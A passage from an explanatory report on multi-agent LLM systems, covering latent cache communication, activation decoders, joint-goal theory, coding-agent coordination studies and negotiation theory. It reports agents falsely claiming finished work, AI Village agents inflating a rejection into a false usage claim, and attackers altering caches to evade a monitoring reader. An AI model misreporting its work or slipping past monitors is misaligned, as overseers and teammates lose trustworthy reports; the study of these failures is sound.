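The receiver must also be able to interpret the numbers. LatentMAS uses identical copies of a model, and DroidSpeak uses models with the same architecture. Cache-to-Cache needs a trained fuser for each pair and direction, so ten models that all exchange caches would need 90 fusers. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that model families differ in their number of layers, the length of their activations and the arrangement of their heads. Its system trains several translators and chooses among them for each token. With translations among Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the receivers answered 57.6% of multiple-choice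 and yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 39.1% for the best earlier method. Their score was 95% of what they achieved when they read the text themselves. On questions whose answer is a passage in the text, the receivers scored higher with a translated cache than with their own. A perfect translation could only have equalled the score with their own cache, so the translators' training probably also helped with the task.

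The cache also exposes what the sender has read. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) points out that each cache entry corresponds to one token of the input, so anyone with the cache and the model's weights may be able to recover the original text. According to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), researchers have recovered text this way, and scrambling the stored numbers reduced what they recovered to noise. Scrambling protects a cache from thieves, but the intended receiver must be able to undo it to use the cache. An insurer's agent that has read a claims file can send a clinic only the text "better cover at the other clinic", but if it sends its cache instead, it might reveal the whole file.

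Sharing a cache also puts the reader at risk. *KVShareArena* (2026) notes that one party can alter a cache before another reads it, and that the reader can't easily verify the contents. Both sides therefore need to trust each other much more than they would with text, which is easiest when they have the same owner.

### Outshift's three protocols

Outshift's proposal for an "Internet of Cognition" includes three kinds of transfer, which Pandey distinguishes by how much of the internal state they keep:

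| Protocol | What it sends | Intended setting | Closest method tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent State Transfer Protocol | Raw activations, so that another model can continue the reasoning | Local clusters | LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache, DroidSpeak |
| Compressed State Transfer Protocol | A shorter, more abstract set of features | Edge devices and long-distance networks with little bandwidth | Thought Communication, in part |
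| Semantic State Transfer Protocol | Symbols, labels or formal logic | Different vendors and models, and decisions that involve people | Structured text messages |

This division fits the conditions above, since raw state goes where bandwidth and trust are greatest, and readable statements go between companies. The compressed protocol is the hardest to justify, because people still can't read what it sends and models from different vendors would still need a common set of features. There is also little evidence on how much content survives compression. Cheng and colleagues tested KVComm, a method that sends only some layers of the cache. With 11 of 36 layers, the receiver answered about 32% of the questions about invented names, compared with 23% with the wrong cache and 100% when LatentMAS sent all the layers. Zhang and Emu cite a compressed relay that matched a full one on several benchmarks,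 but if the receiver hardly needed the content, that result is weak evidence that the content survived compression.

### If people cannot read the exchange

A log of text messages contains exactly what the receiver got. It may not show why the sender wrote a message, but someone investigating a mistake can at least see whether anyone mentioned the drug history. A log of latent messages would be gigabytes of numbers. Supporters of latent transfer can reply that software can decode the numbers, that agents can record a text version alongside them, or that a single owner can keep them inside its own cluster.

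Researchers have made progress on decoding. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They rewarded descriptions that led to more accurate reconstructions. The reconstructions recovered 60 to 80% of the variation between activations. In one test, a description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to match about half the time, so the description captured something that influenced the output.

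But descriptions can be wrong. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, but that is little help to someone who needs an exact detail, such as a dose. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that further training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training method slowed the increase in unsupported details without losing the benefit.

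*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the reward itself, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still wrongly explain what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a supporting result. One decoder's text identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers trained on the activations themselves were better at sorting them into categories. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text matched or beat the decoders on some common tests. Those tests therefore can't show that a decoder reveals anything beyond the input, which an investigator usually already has.

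Decoding would also cancel much of the gain in speed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says its method writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 200 tokens each, describing 40 latent thoughts would take 8,000 tokens. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a team of Qwen3-8B agents communicating in text wrote a total of about 2,300 tokens per school mathematics problem.

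Checking particular facts takes fewer resources. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small reader to answer set questions about a cache and compared its answers with what the sender had publicly stated. On artificial messages, it caught 93.1% of caches that didn't match the statement and raised a false alarm on about 5% of those that did. It was much weaker against deliberate deception. When an attacker who knew the system made small changes to the cache, in about 70% of cases the receiver gave the answer the attacker wanted and the reader raised no alarm. The reader sees only a compressed version of the cache, and some changes to the cache don't alter that version.

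A text version recorded alongside the latent message may not include everything that influenced the receiver. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts latent thoughts into text, and *HyLaT* (2026) describes agents that send latent and text messages together, but neither design guarantees that the text is complete. A developer could test this by giving the receiver only the text and checking whether it makes the same decisions. The log is incomplete if the decisions differ, but if they match, the text would have been enough and the latent message only saved time.

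Keeping the exchange inside one owner's cluster solves most of the problems with access, bandwidth and trust, but even the owner can't read the messages. Nobody can read a single model's activations either, so the owner could treat the whole group as one large model and check what it produces. This is reasonable for a group that solves a mathematics problem. It is less reasonable for agents that book, prescribe and pay along the way, because the people supervising them need to find out which agent made a mistake.

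Reusing caches, as DroidSpeak does, avoids most of this trade-off. People can still read the text, and anyone with the sender's model can recompute the cache from it to check that the two match. A hospital could use this method among its own agents to save reading time and still send the insurer ordinary text. Latent thoughts have no original text to check against, and their accuracy advantage is still too small and uncertain to make up for that when a mistake could harm a patient.

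## What it takes for agents to share a goal

Agents can have the same information and the same instruction and still not share a goal. A joint goal is one that agents hold as a group, with duties to each other about pursuing it and dropping it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what those duties are. Recent experiments with coding agents raise the question of whether dividing the work well could replace those duties.

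### The same aim is not a joint goal

The philosopher John Searle imagined a class of business-school graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that selfish behaviour benefits everyone. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing their own interests and believes the others will do the same. The graduates have matching individual intentions and the right beliefs about each other, but they aren't acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* presents the case as a counterexample to the theory that such intentions and beliefs are enough for acting together.

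*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) draws the same distinction with traffic. Drivers on an ordinary road act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules, but only drivers who travel as a convoy are a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) considers a convoy whose members have only individual intentions. Driver A is to lead driver B until B knows the rest of the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can no longer intend to lead B home, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Similarly, B might recognise the road and pull over to enjoy the scenery.

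The convoy is fragile even if neither of these things happens. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A has given up, and make other plans. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

A team of coding agents can fail in the same way. Suppose a program stores recent results in a cache. Agent A promises to change the program's `get` function so that it can skip the cache, and agent B builds a refresh button that relies on this. Halfway through, A drops the change without telling B. B finishes the button, which shows old data. A definition of a joint goal should explain what A did wrong.

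### Searle, Bratman and Gilbert

Searle argues that people who act together have a special kind of intention, a "we-intention", which can't be reduced to ordinary ones. If it starts to rain in a park and everybody runs to the same shelter, each person intends only to get there, but dancers who make the same movements in a performance each run because "we" are performing. A we-intention exists in one person's head, though, and it can be mistaken. Somebody can think "we are pushing this car" while the other person is only stretching before a run. In the coding case, B still thinks "we are adding a refresh button" after A has stopped. Searle doesn't specify how the two agents' intentions have to be related, so his account doesn't identify A's mistake.

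Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, uses only ordinary intentions but connects them tightly. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

- each intends that they travel there together;
- each intends this to happen partly because of the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of a car;
- each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way;
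- each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal;
- both can know all of this.

Bratman claims that these conditions are sufficient, but leaves open whether other arrangements would be too. He also uses the fourth condition to answer the objection that nobody can intend what "we" will do, since that is partly up to the other person. He replies that if your intention depends on mine, I can be confident that we will both go as long as I still intend it.

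If A still intends that the two agents deliver a working button, Bratman can say that dropping the change was irrational, because the goal requires it. If A has abandoned the goal, the shared intention has ended. A may owe B a warning because it made a promise, but Bratman treats such obligations as an addition to a shared intention. He argues that members of a string quartet who all denied having any obligations to each other could still play together.

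In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), Margaret Gilbert treats obligation as essential to sharing an intention. People share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". They enter this commitment by openly expressing that they are ready for it, and none of them can change or cancel it without the others' agreement. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for her, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert's account settles the case of the coding team most directly, since A owed B the change and only B could release A from it.

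The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers find the ban on withdrawing alone too strong. The ban would also be a bad rule for software. If A discovers that the change would expose users' passwords, it should stop at once, without waiting for B to agree, and then tell B.

### The joint persistent goal

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes wanted a definition precise enough to predict when team members will communicate. They start with a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that its reason q for wanting p no longer holds.

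The obvious extension to a team is to put mutual belief, the counterpart of common knowledge for beliefs that may be wrong, in place of belief. Both agents would then keep the goal until they mutually believed that it was met or impossible. But an agent that privately learns the goal is impossible can't go on wanting it, so it would break the definition before it had a chance to tell anyone. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a weaker state. Agent x has p as a weak goal if one of these holds:

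- x doesn't believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- x believes that p is true, and wants both agents to believe this mutually;
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants both agents to believe this mutually.

Two agents then have a joint persistent goal p, for the reason q, under three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that p is false.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
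3. They mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, and this continues until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

Levesque and colleagues prove that each agent in this state is also individually committed to p. If one agent privately discovers that p is true or impossible, they show, it replaces that commitment with a commitment to tell the other. In the convoy, when B recognises the road, he has to signal before turning off. Each driver can also keep going despite doubts about the other, because the other is committed to telling him if the effort has become useless.

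A goal can also become pointless. Suppose A learns that the customer no longer wants a refresh button. This is a change in q, and none of the three kinds of weak goal covers it. The joint goal still lasts until both agents believe that q is false, so A has to keep working or convince B first. A later version of the theory explicitly requires an agent to report when it discovers that the goal is met, impossible or pointless.

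This definition explains what A did wrong in most versions of the coding case. If A found the change impossible, it should have said so. If A lost track of the change when the program shortened its context, it failed to keep the goal. But the definition covers only what agents believe and tell each other, not whether they are right. If A wrongly believes that it has made the change and tells B, and B believes it, they mutually believe that the goal is met. The joint goal then ends as the definition requires, even though the button still doesn't work.

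Levesque and colleagues also assume that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. Over an unreliable channel, agents face the generals' problem, in which no number of confirmations is enough to establish mutual belief. In practice, agents can work around this by including an expiry date in the reason q. For example, they could agree to pursue the change until Friday noon, after which neither is bound, even if messages have been lost.

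### SharedPlans and STEAM

A group can be committed to a goal without having a workable plan for it. The SharedPlans theory, which Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus extended to larger groups in the 1990s, specifies what members have to believe and intend about their plan. They need to agree on a recipe, a set of steps that would achieve the goal. Some member or subgroup must intend to do each step and be able to do it. The other members intend *that* the step succeeds, which gives them a reason to help and to avoid getting in the way.

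Most plans are incomplete when work begins, and the theory allows for partial plans that the group fills in as it goes. When A drops its change, the team's plan becomes partial again because nobody is doing one of the steps. B's intention that A succeed also gives B a reason to check on A instead of waiting for a report.

Milind Tambe put both theories into a working system, STEAM, in 1997. Tambe had been developing simulated helicopter pilots for military training, with coordination rules written separately for each situation. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander recognised that the mission was complete and flew home alone.

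STEAM replaced many of these special rules with general ones. A pilot who learns that a team goal is met, impossible or irrelevant must make sure the team knows before dropping the goal. The system also records how members' roles depend on each other, for example whether the team needs every scout or only one. If an essential role fails, the team looks for someone to take it over.

Telling everybody everything would flood the radio, so STEAM weighs the cost of each message. In simplified form, an agent sends one if

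P × M > C

where P is the probability that its teammates don't already know, M is the cost if they act on the wrong assumption, and C is the cost of the message. If there is a 90% chance that B hasn't noticed the missing change and the mistake would cost an hour of rework, silence costs 54 minutes on average, far more than a message.

### Agents with compatible coding tasks

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether current coding agents work well as teammates. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents have to add different but compatible features to the same code. The agents edit separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features.

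Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent assigned both features. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, which reduced conflicting edits but made no statistically significant difference to success. The agents often agreed on who would change which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, they divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values that their functions should use.

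In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature that must also work. If every agent succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs, all three would succeed 57% of the time and all four 47%. The observed rates were lower, so larger groups seem to have had additional trouble coordinating.

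Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if that work didn't exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | Agents didn't share information, or didn't answer questions | 26% |

In one of the broken commitments, an agent promised to add a check at the start of a `get` function and later reported it as finished, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't see the agent's copy of the code. A false report like this satisfies the definition of a joint persistent goal. The most common cause, expectation, is closer to a failure of Bratman's third condition, because the agents knew each other's plans but didn't adjust their own to fit.

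The comparison with a single agent doesn't show how much of the loss comes from poor commitment. The single agent read both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair read only its own. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, separated some of these differences. They wrote 155 pairs of requests that two developers might independently give to their agents. In "complementary" pairs, the two changes have to use a common interface. In "contradictory" pairs, both change the same code in ways that clash, although a solution that satisfies both requests always exists. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs:

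| Set-up | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |
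| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

Awareness and messages helped little. Explicit checkpoints, at which agents announced each change and reconciled it with the other's, raised success to at most 32% and 77%. Average success on contradictory tasks also fell from 60% to 19% across six set-ups with smaller open models when the agents worked at the same time.

The last row of the table comes closest to a test of a shared goal. Each agent saw the other's request and was told to solve both problems together, and the pair did almost as well as the single agent. In 85% of their conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents chose one of them to own the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. But this set-up gave the agents both more information and a common task, so the result doesn't show which made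 the difference. The set-up also used 2.7 times as many tokens as a single agent on the contradictory tasks, after weighting by price. In 15% of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

The agents in this study mostly discussed the right things. When they could message each other, they reached a concrete agreement in 59% of their conversations about contradictory tasks and 74% of those about complementary ones. But they left about a third of their messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some agreements failed even though both agents tried to keep them, for example because each left the merging to the other. Mediratta and colleagues also found that showing an agent the history of earlier edits raised the share of handovers in which it overwrote its predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. An agent that saw who had made a change often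 treated it as a failed attempt at its own task. Without the history, it sometimes accepted the same code as part of the program and built on it.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), a widely cited study, sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Roughly a third of the failures fall under inter-agent misalignment, which covers agents that restart a conversation, don't ask for clarification, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore what another agent said, or act against their own reasoning. The study therefore doesn't show that a third of failures come from misaligned goals. Drifting off the task comes closest to a problem with goals, but it doesn't mean that two agents had different goals.

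### Schedules and checked promises

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, argues that coordination among coding agents is a scheduling problem. In Muku's system, each job comes with a list of the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. Before work starts, a planner does three things:

1. It puts jobs that change the same file into different batches, so that they don't run at the same time.
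2. It orders the merges so that a change to an interface comes before any code that uses the new version.
3. It tells each agent which files it may edit and which interface changes it must allow for.

Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this planner with no coordination and with a system that warns agents about possible conflicts. In one test, an agent replaces an invoice's `amount` field, in dollars, with `amountCents` while another agent writes code to add up invoices. The two changes merge without a conflict, but the total is wrong if the second agent uses the old field. With no coordination or with a warning, Claude Opus 4.8 never produced a working result in 15 attempts. With the planner, it succeeded all 15 times. GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five attempts with the planner, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

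These results don't establish that scheduling made the difference. From the warning, an agent learned only that a teammate might be editing something, while the planner gave the second agent the exact details of the new field. A detailed message at the right time might have worked just as well. Muku also supplied the lists of files and interfaces by hand. A planner that had to work them out from an ordinary request would sometimes get them wrong, and the guarantee against conflicts would then fail. The most useful live result for the scheduling argument may be that, in five runs, no agent edited a file the planner had told it to leave alone.

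AECP, the system for software teams that passes findings between agents, also checks whether agents keep their promises. Before writing a module, an agent records what the module will contain, how other code can call it and what it will return. AECP turns this record into a placeholder that other agents can import straight away. When the module is finished, AECP compares it with the record and rejects it if they don't match. In Xue and colleagues' test with Claude Opus 4.6, these checks caught at least one broken agreement in 54% of projects.

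A promised a change inside an existing function. AECP reads the code without running it, so A's work passes if the function still has the right name, inputs and kind of output, even if A never made the change. The missing check from CooperBench could get through in the same way. If A had promised a new function and never written it, AECP would reject the work because the placeholder would still be there. Catching a missing change inside an existing function takes a test of what the function does, preferably one that A and B agree on before they start.

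### Large groups and long projects

Anthropic's search for security flaws shows how much a group can do when its members hardly depend on each other. The group of 45 agents found 266 flaws, while the independent agents found 21. The group found only 12 of those 21, despite its larger budget and wider search area. Its members reviewed each other's findings, built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. But one agent missing a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's work, so the experiment hardly tested whether the agents kept commitments.

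In an experiment where groups of agents built a game, Anthropic tried three ways of organising them: telling agents to form teams, assigning roles such as artist or play tester, and appointing one agent as chief executive. None made much difference, and the agents merged a smaller share of their changes as the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. Agents running the same model also tended to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

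These experiments lasted hours, but the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, has run for over a year. It gives agents a common goal for one to three weeks at a time, along with their own computers, memory files and a group chat. It began with four agents and now has 27, from several companies. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following the Village as an outside observer. The Village has no control group, so her account can show ways that long projects go wrong but not how often they do.

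The agents often can't tell when they have achieved an open-ended goal. During a brainstorm about tasks for human helpers, they took less than five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense as a response to the one before. They also stop too early. When one agent announces that it is finishing for the day, others tend to do the same. In Levesque and colleagues' terms, they drop the goal together although it is neither met nor impossible.

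The agents can also wrongly agree that they have succeeded. While working on a project to reduce poverty, they built a website that checks which benefits people can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as evidence that the site was useful and exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, eventually telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. A duty to report success would not have prevented this, because the agents believed they had succeeded and were already reporting it.

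Agents in the Village also leave many of their records unused. According to Kozobarich, they write guides for newcomers but don't direct newcomers to them, and they rediscover lessons that earlier agents wrote down. To pursue a joint goal for weeks, agents therefore need both a shared file that states the goal and something that makes them reread it and compare their current work with it.

### Joint intentions or good scheduling

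The coding experiments strongly support scheduling. When Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked one after the other, their success rate on contradictory tasks rose from 16% to 54%, without any theory of teamwork. An agent that knew both requests and delegated them did slightly better. The newer models in Anthropic's game experiment got their changes accepted mostly by dividing up the files.

Mediratta and colleagues object that taking turns becomes impractical in large organisations, because the last of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others. This objection is weaker against a planner like Muku's, which makes agents wait only when their work overlaps. But such a planner must know in advance what every job will change. Developers who independently send agents into the same code may not know about each other, so nobody would have a full list of the planned changes.

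A schedule also depends on facts that may change after it is made. In the patient's case, the appointment and the prescription fitted together until the clinic cancelled. No timetable would have made the scheduling agent warn the pharmacy agent, and a planner could have arranged something new only if it had learned of the cancellation. Even agents with a good schedule therefore need one duty from the theory of joint goals, which is to report when a step is finished, impossible or no longer needed.

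Agents can follow that rule without having intentions in any philosophical sense, and the program that runs them can enforce much of it. The program can keep a promised step open until a test passes. It can also prevent an agent from finishing while one of its steps is open unless the agent gives a reason, which the program then sends to every agent that depends on the step. For software with good tests, this would deal with both A's silent omission and its false report. It would work even though nobody can inspect a language model's beliefs, because the program checks only what the agent has done and reported.

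Such rules work less well when nobody can write the test or list the dependencies beforehand. A teammate who wants the whole project to succeed may notice a problem that no rule mentions, or help with somebody else's step. The experiments so far can't show whether language-model agents would do this reliably, because each agent's tasks are fixed at the start. A better test would give three teams the same sound schedule, then make one step impossible halfway through in a way that only one agent can see. One team would have just the schedule, another would also have the reporting rule, and the third would be told to treat the whole project as a joint goal. If the second team recovered as well as the third, a schedule and a reporting rule would be enough for that kind of work.

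## Negotiation: offers, concessions and the limits of agreement

Agents that don't share a goal can still make a deal, as long as each prefers it to no deal. In a negotiation, parties with different preferences exchange proposals, and a proposal takes effect only if every party consents. Economists have worked out how such parties might divide the gains from a deal, and computer scientists have turned some of these ideas into procedures for software. But no procedure guarantees that agents with private preferences will find every worthwhile deal, and agents may break the deals they make.

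### What counts as negotiation

Suppose two research groups at a hospital share a computer cluster with 100 free hours next week. Agent A works for one group and agent B for the other, and each wants as many hours as possible. The agents negotiate when they want the same hours and each can turn down the other's proposal. If B only asks whether an "hour" means one processor or the whole machine, that is clarification. If the cluster's manager orders B to run both groups' jobs, that is task assignment, because B has no say in the terms. If A convinces B that B's job will take only 20 hours, that is persuasion, because it changes what B believes it needs.

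A concession that makes sense in a negotiation can be a mistake in a dispute about facts. Two groups that want the same hours may both be satisfied with splitting them, but a compromise between a right diagnosis and a wrong one helps nobody. VentureBeat reports that Outshift staged debates among teams of five agents, and that in 75% of the debates the agents backed off their positions and all agreed on the wrong outcome. The article doesn't describe the tasks, so the figure is hard to generalise.

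The scheduling agent and the insurance agent should ask the patient to choose between an early appointment and a cheaper one, since this is not really a matter for bargaining either. Their instructions conflict, but both act for the same patient, who gains nothing from a fair split between the two agents.

### Which deals are possible

The disagreement point is what each party gets if the negotiation fails. If A's group could find 10 hours elsewhere and B's group could find 30, any deal both accept must give A at least 10 hours and B at least 30.

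A deal is Pareto efficient if no other possible deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. If A and B are dividing 100 hours, giving A 40 and B 50 is inefficient because ten hours go unused. But every division that uses all of them is efficient, from 70 for A and 30 for B to 10 for A and 90 for B, so efficiency doesn't determine how to divide the hours.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions that a reasonable division should meet. It should be efficient, and it should treat parties in identical positions equally. It should not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains. And if a deal that the parties would not have chosen becomes unavailable, the result should stay the same. Nash proved that only one solution meets all four, which is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If every hour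 is equally valuable to a group, the agents should maximise

(x − 10)(y − 30), where x + y = 100

Here x is A's share and y is B's. Replacing y with 100 − x gives (x − 10)(70 − x), which is largest at x = 40, halfway between 10 and 70. So A gets 40 hours and B gets 60, and each gains 30 compared with no deal.

Nash's fourth condition is the most disputed. Suppose A's job can use at most 50 hours. Nash's solution still gives A 40 hours and B 60, because the limit only removes deals the agents would not have chosen. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should instead get the same fraction of the most it could have gained. A could now gain at most 40 hours and B at most 60. If each gets 60% of its maximum gain, A ends up with 34 hours and B with 66. Both principles are reasonable, so a developer who wants agents to divide things fairly has to choose a definition of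 fairness.

Nash's result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If A could find 30 hours elsewhere, the solution would be 50 hours each. A therefore benefits from finding a real alternative, or from inventing one if B can't check it.

### Why patience pays

Nash's solution doesn't describe how the parties reach a deal. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining between two players who take turns making offers. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies the value of player 1's share by a discount factor d₁ and player 2's by d₂. With a factor of 0.9, a player loses 10% of the value by waiting one round.

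Let x be the share player 1 gets when it makes the offer, and y the share player 2 gets when it makes the offer. Each proposer offers the other exactly what the other could get by waiting a round:

1 − x = d₂y
1 − y = d₁x

Solving these equations gives x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). With d₁ = 0.9 and d₂ = 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. Player 2 accepts the other 29% because the 36% it could get by making the next offer would be worth only 29% after the delay. The players agree at once, but how much each would lose by waiting determines the split.

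If player 2 makes the first offer, player 1 still gets 64%. Patience therefore matters more here than going first, because a player that loses little by waiting has less reason to accept a poor offer. A software agent's patience comes mainly from its user's deadline and the cost of keeping it running. Agents can also exchange offers so quickly that they lose hardly any value between rounds. The advantage of going first then disappears, but the more patient player in this example still gets about 68%. Revealing a user's deadline may therefore weaken an agent's position as much as revealing a price limit.

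### Procedures for software agents

Reid Smith's Contract Net, published in 1980, is one of the oldest procedures for distributing work among programs:

1. Announce. A manager agent describes a task, the agents that may bid, what a bid must contain and the deadline.
2. Bid. Agents that want the task reply with their terms.
3. Award. The manager chooses a bid and gives that agent the task.

The procedure resembles task assignment, but agents can decline to bid and can compete on terms such as price or speed. It works well for one manager with several possible suppliers, but less well for A and B because the basic version has no counter-offers.

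In their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin set out the monotonic concession protocol, a procedure they developed for two equal parties. Each agent proposes a deal in each round. They agree if either agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other asked for. Otherwise each can repeat its proposal or make one that is better for the other side, but neither can take back a concession. If neither concedes, the negotiation fails.

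Rosenschein and Zlotkin combined this with a rule from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen for deciding who should concede. Each agent calculates its willingness to risk failure:

(gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal

An agent with a low result would lose little by accepting the other's proposal, compared with what it would lose if the talks failed, so it concedes. It concedes just enough that the other agent has to concede next. If the agents bargain in whole hours, part of the exchange looks like this:

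| A proposes (A/B) | B proposes (A/B) | A's willingness to risk failure | B's willingness to risk failure | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 30/70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | A |
| 49/51 | 30/70 | 0.49 | 0.48 | B |
| 49/51 | 32/68 | 0.44 | 0.45 | A |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 41/59 | 40/60 | 0.032 | 0.033 | A |

A then accepts 40/60, which is Nash's solution. The negotiation reaches this solution because the agent with the lower result is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains. But each agent has to know how much the other would gain from every proposal, and in practice it often has to rely on what the other reports.

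In argumentation-based negotiation, agents also give reasons, which can change what the parties want. Suppose B insists on 60 hours because its group must submit a report on Friday. If A replies that the deadline has moved by a week, B may agree to run half its job later. That deal wasn't among the divisions they had been discussing, so exchanging numbers alone would not have produced it. Earlier systems needed reasons in a formal language, whereas language models can give them in ordinary text. Language models can also easily invent reasons, so B should check the new deadline before it gives up any hours.

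### What private valuations rule out

Agents can gain by lying about their preferences, as A would by inventing another source of hours. Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied similar lies among agents that exchange delivery jobs. One agent might hide a letter it has to deliver, or claim to have a letter that doesn't exist. The other agent can expose an invented letter by asking to see it, unless the liar can produce one on demand.

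Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private valuations create a problem no procedure can fully solve. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- One seller has an item that one buyer might want.
- Each knows privately how much the item is worth to them, and neither valuation provides information about the other.
- The ranges of possible valuations overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
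- Each tries to get the largest average gain in money, and can walk away.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no procedure leads self-interested parties to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

For example, suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at somewhere from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. Both submit a sealed price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. A buyer who bids their full valuation pays more than necessary. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of their own valuation plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two-thirds of theirs plus $25. A buyer who values the item at $80 bids $61.67, and a seller who values it at $60 asks for $65. They don't trade, although a trade would have gained them $20 in total.

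In this equilibrium, the parties trade only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. They get 84% of the possible gains on average, because the trades they miss are the less valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better in this example. Fixing the price at $50 in advance removes any reason to lie, since each side only says yes or no, but the parties then get only 75% of the gains.

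The problem would remain even with better language models, longer conversations or a neutral arbiter that collects both valuations. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration of such an arbiter, in which a personal agent books a hotel room. The buyer sets a mandate, the hotel submits a sealed bid, and ordinary code without a language model determines whether a deal is possible. The buyer must separately approve the deal before payment. Cognizant sensibly chose ordinary code because a language model might reveal its user's limit or exceed its authority. But hiding the limit from the hotel doesn't make it safe for the buyer to state it honestly. If the code splits the difference, for example, the buyer could pay less by stating a lower maximum.

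The theorem doesn't apply if a subsidy makes honesty worthwhile, as it can, and the losses shrink in markets with many buyers and sellers. An arbiter could also read the agents' instructions to find out what their users want, but users who knew this would have a reason to write misleading instructions.

### Making a deal hold

Even if A and B agree, each may do better by breaking the agreement. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so a promise to cooperate is worthless by itself. Several devices change this:

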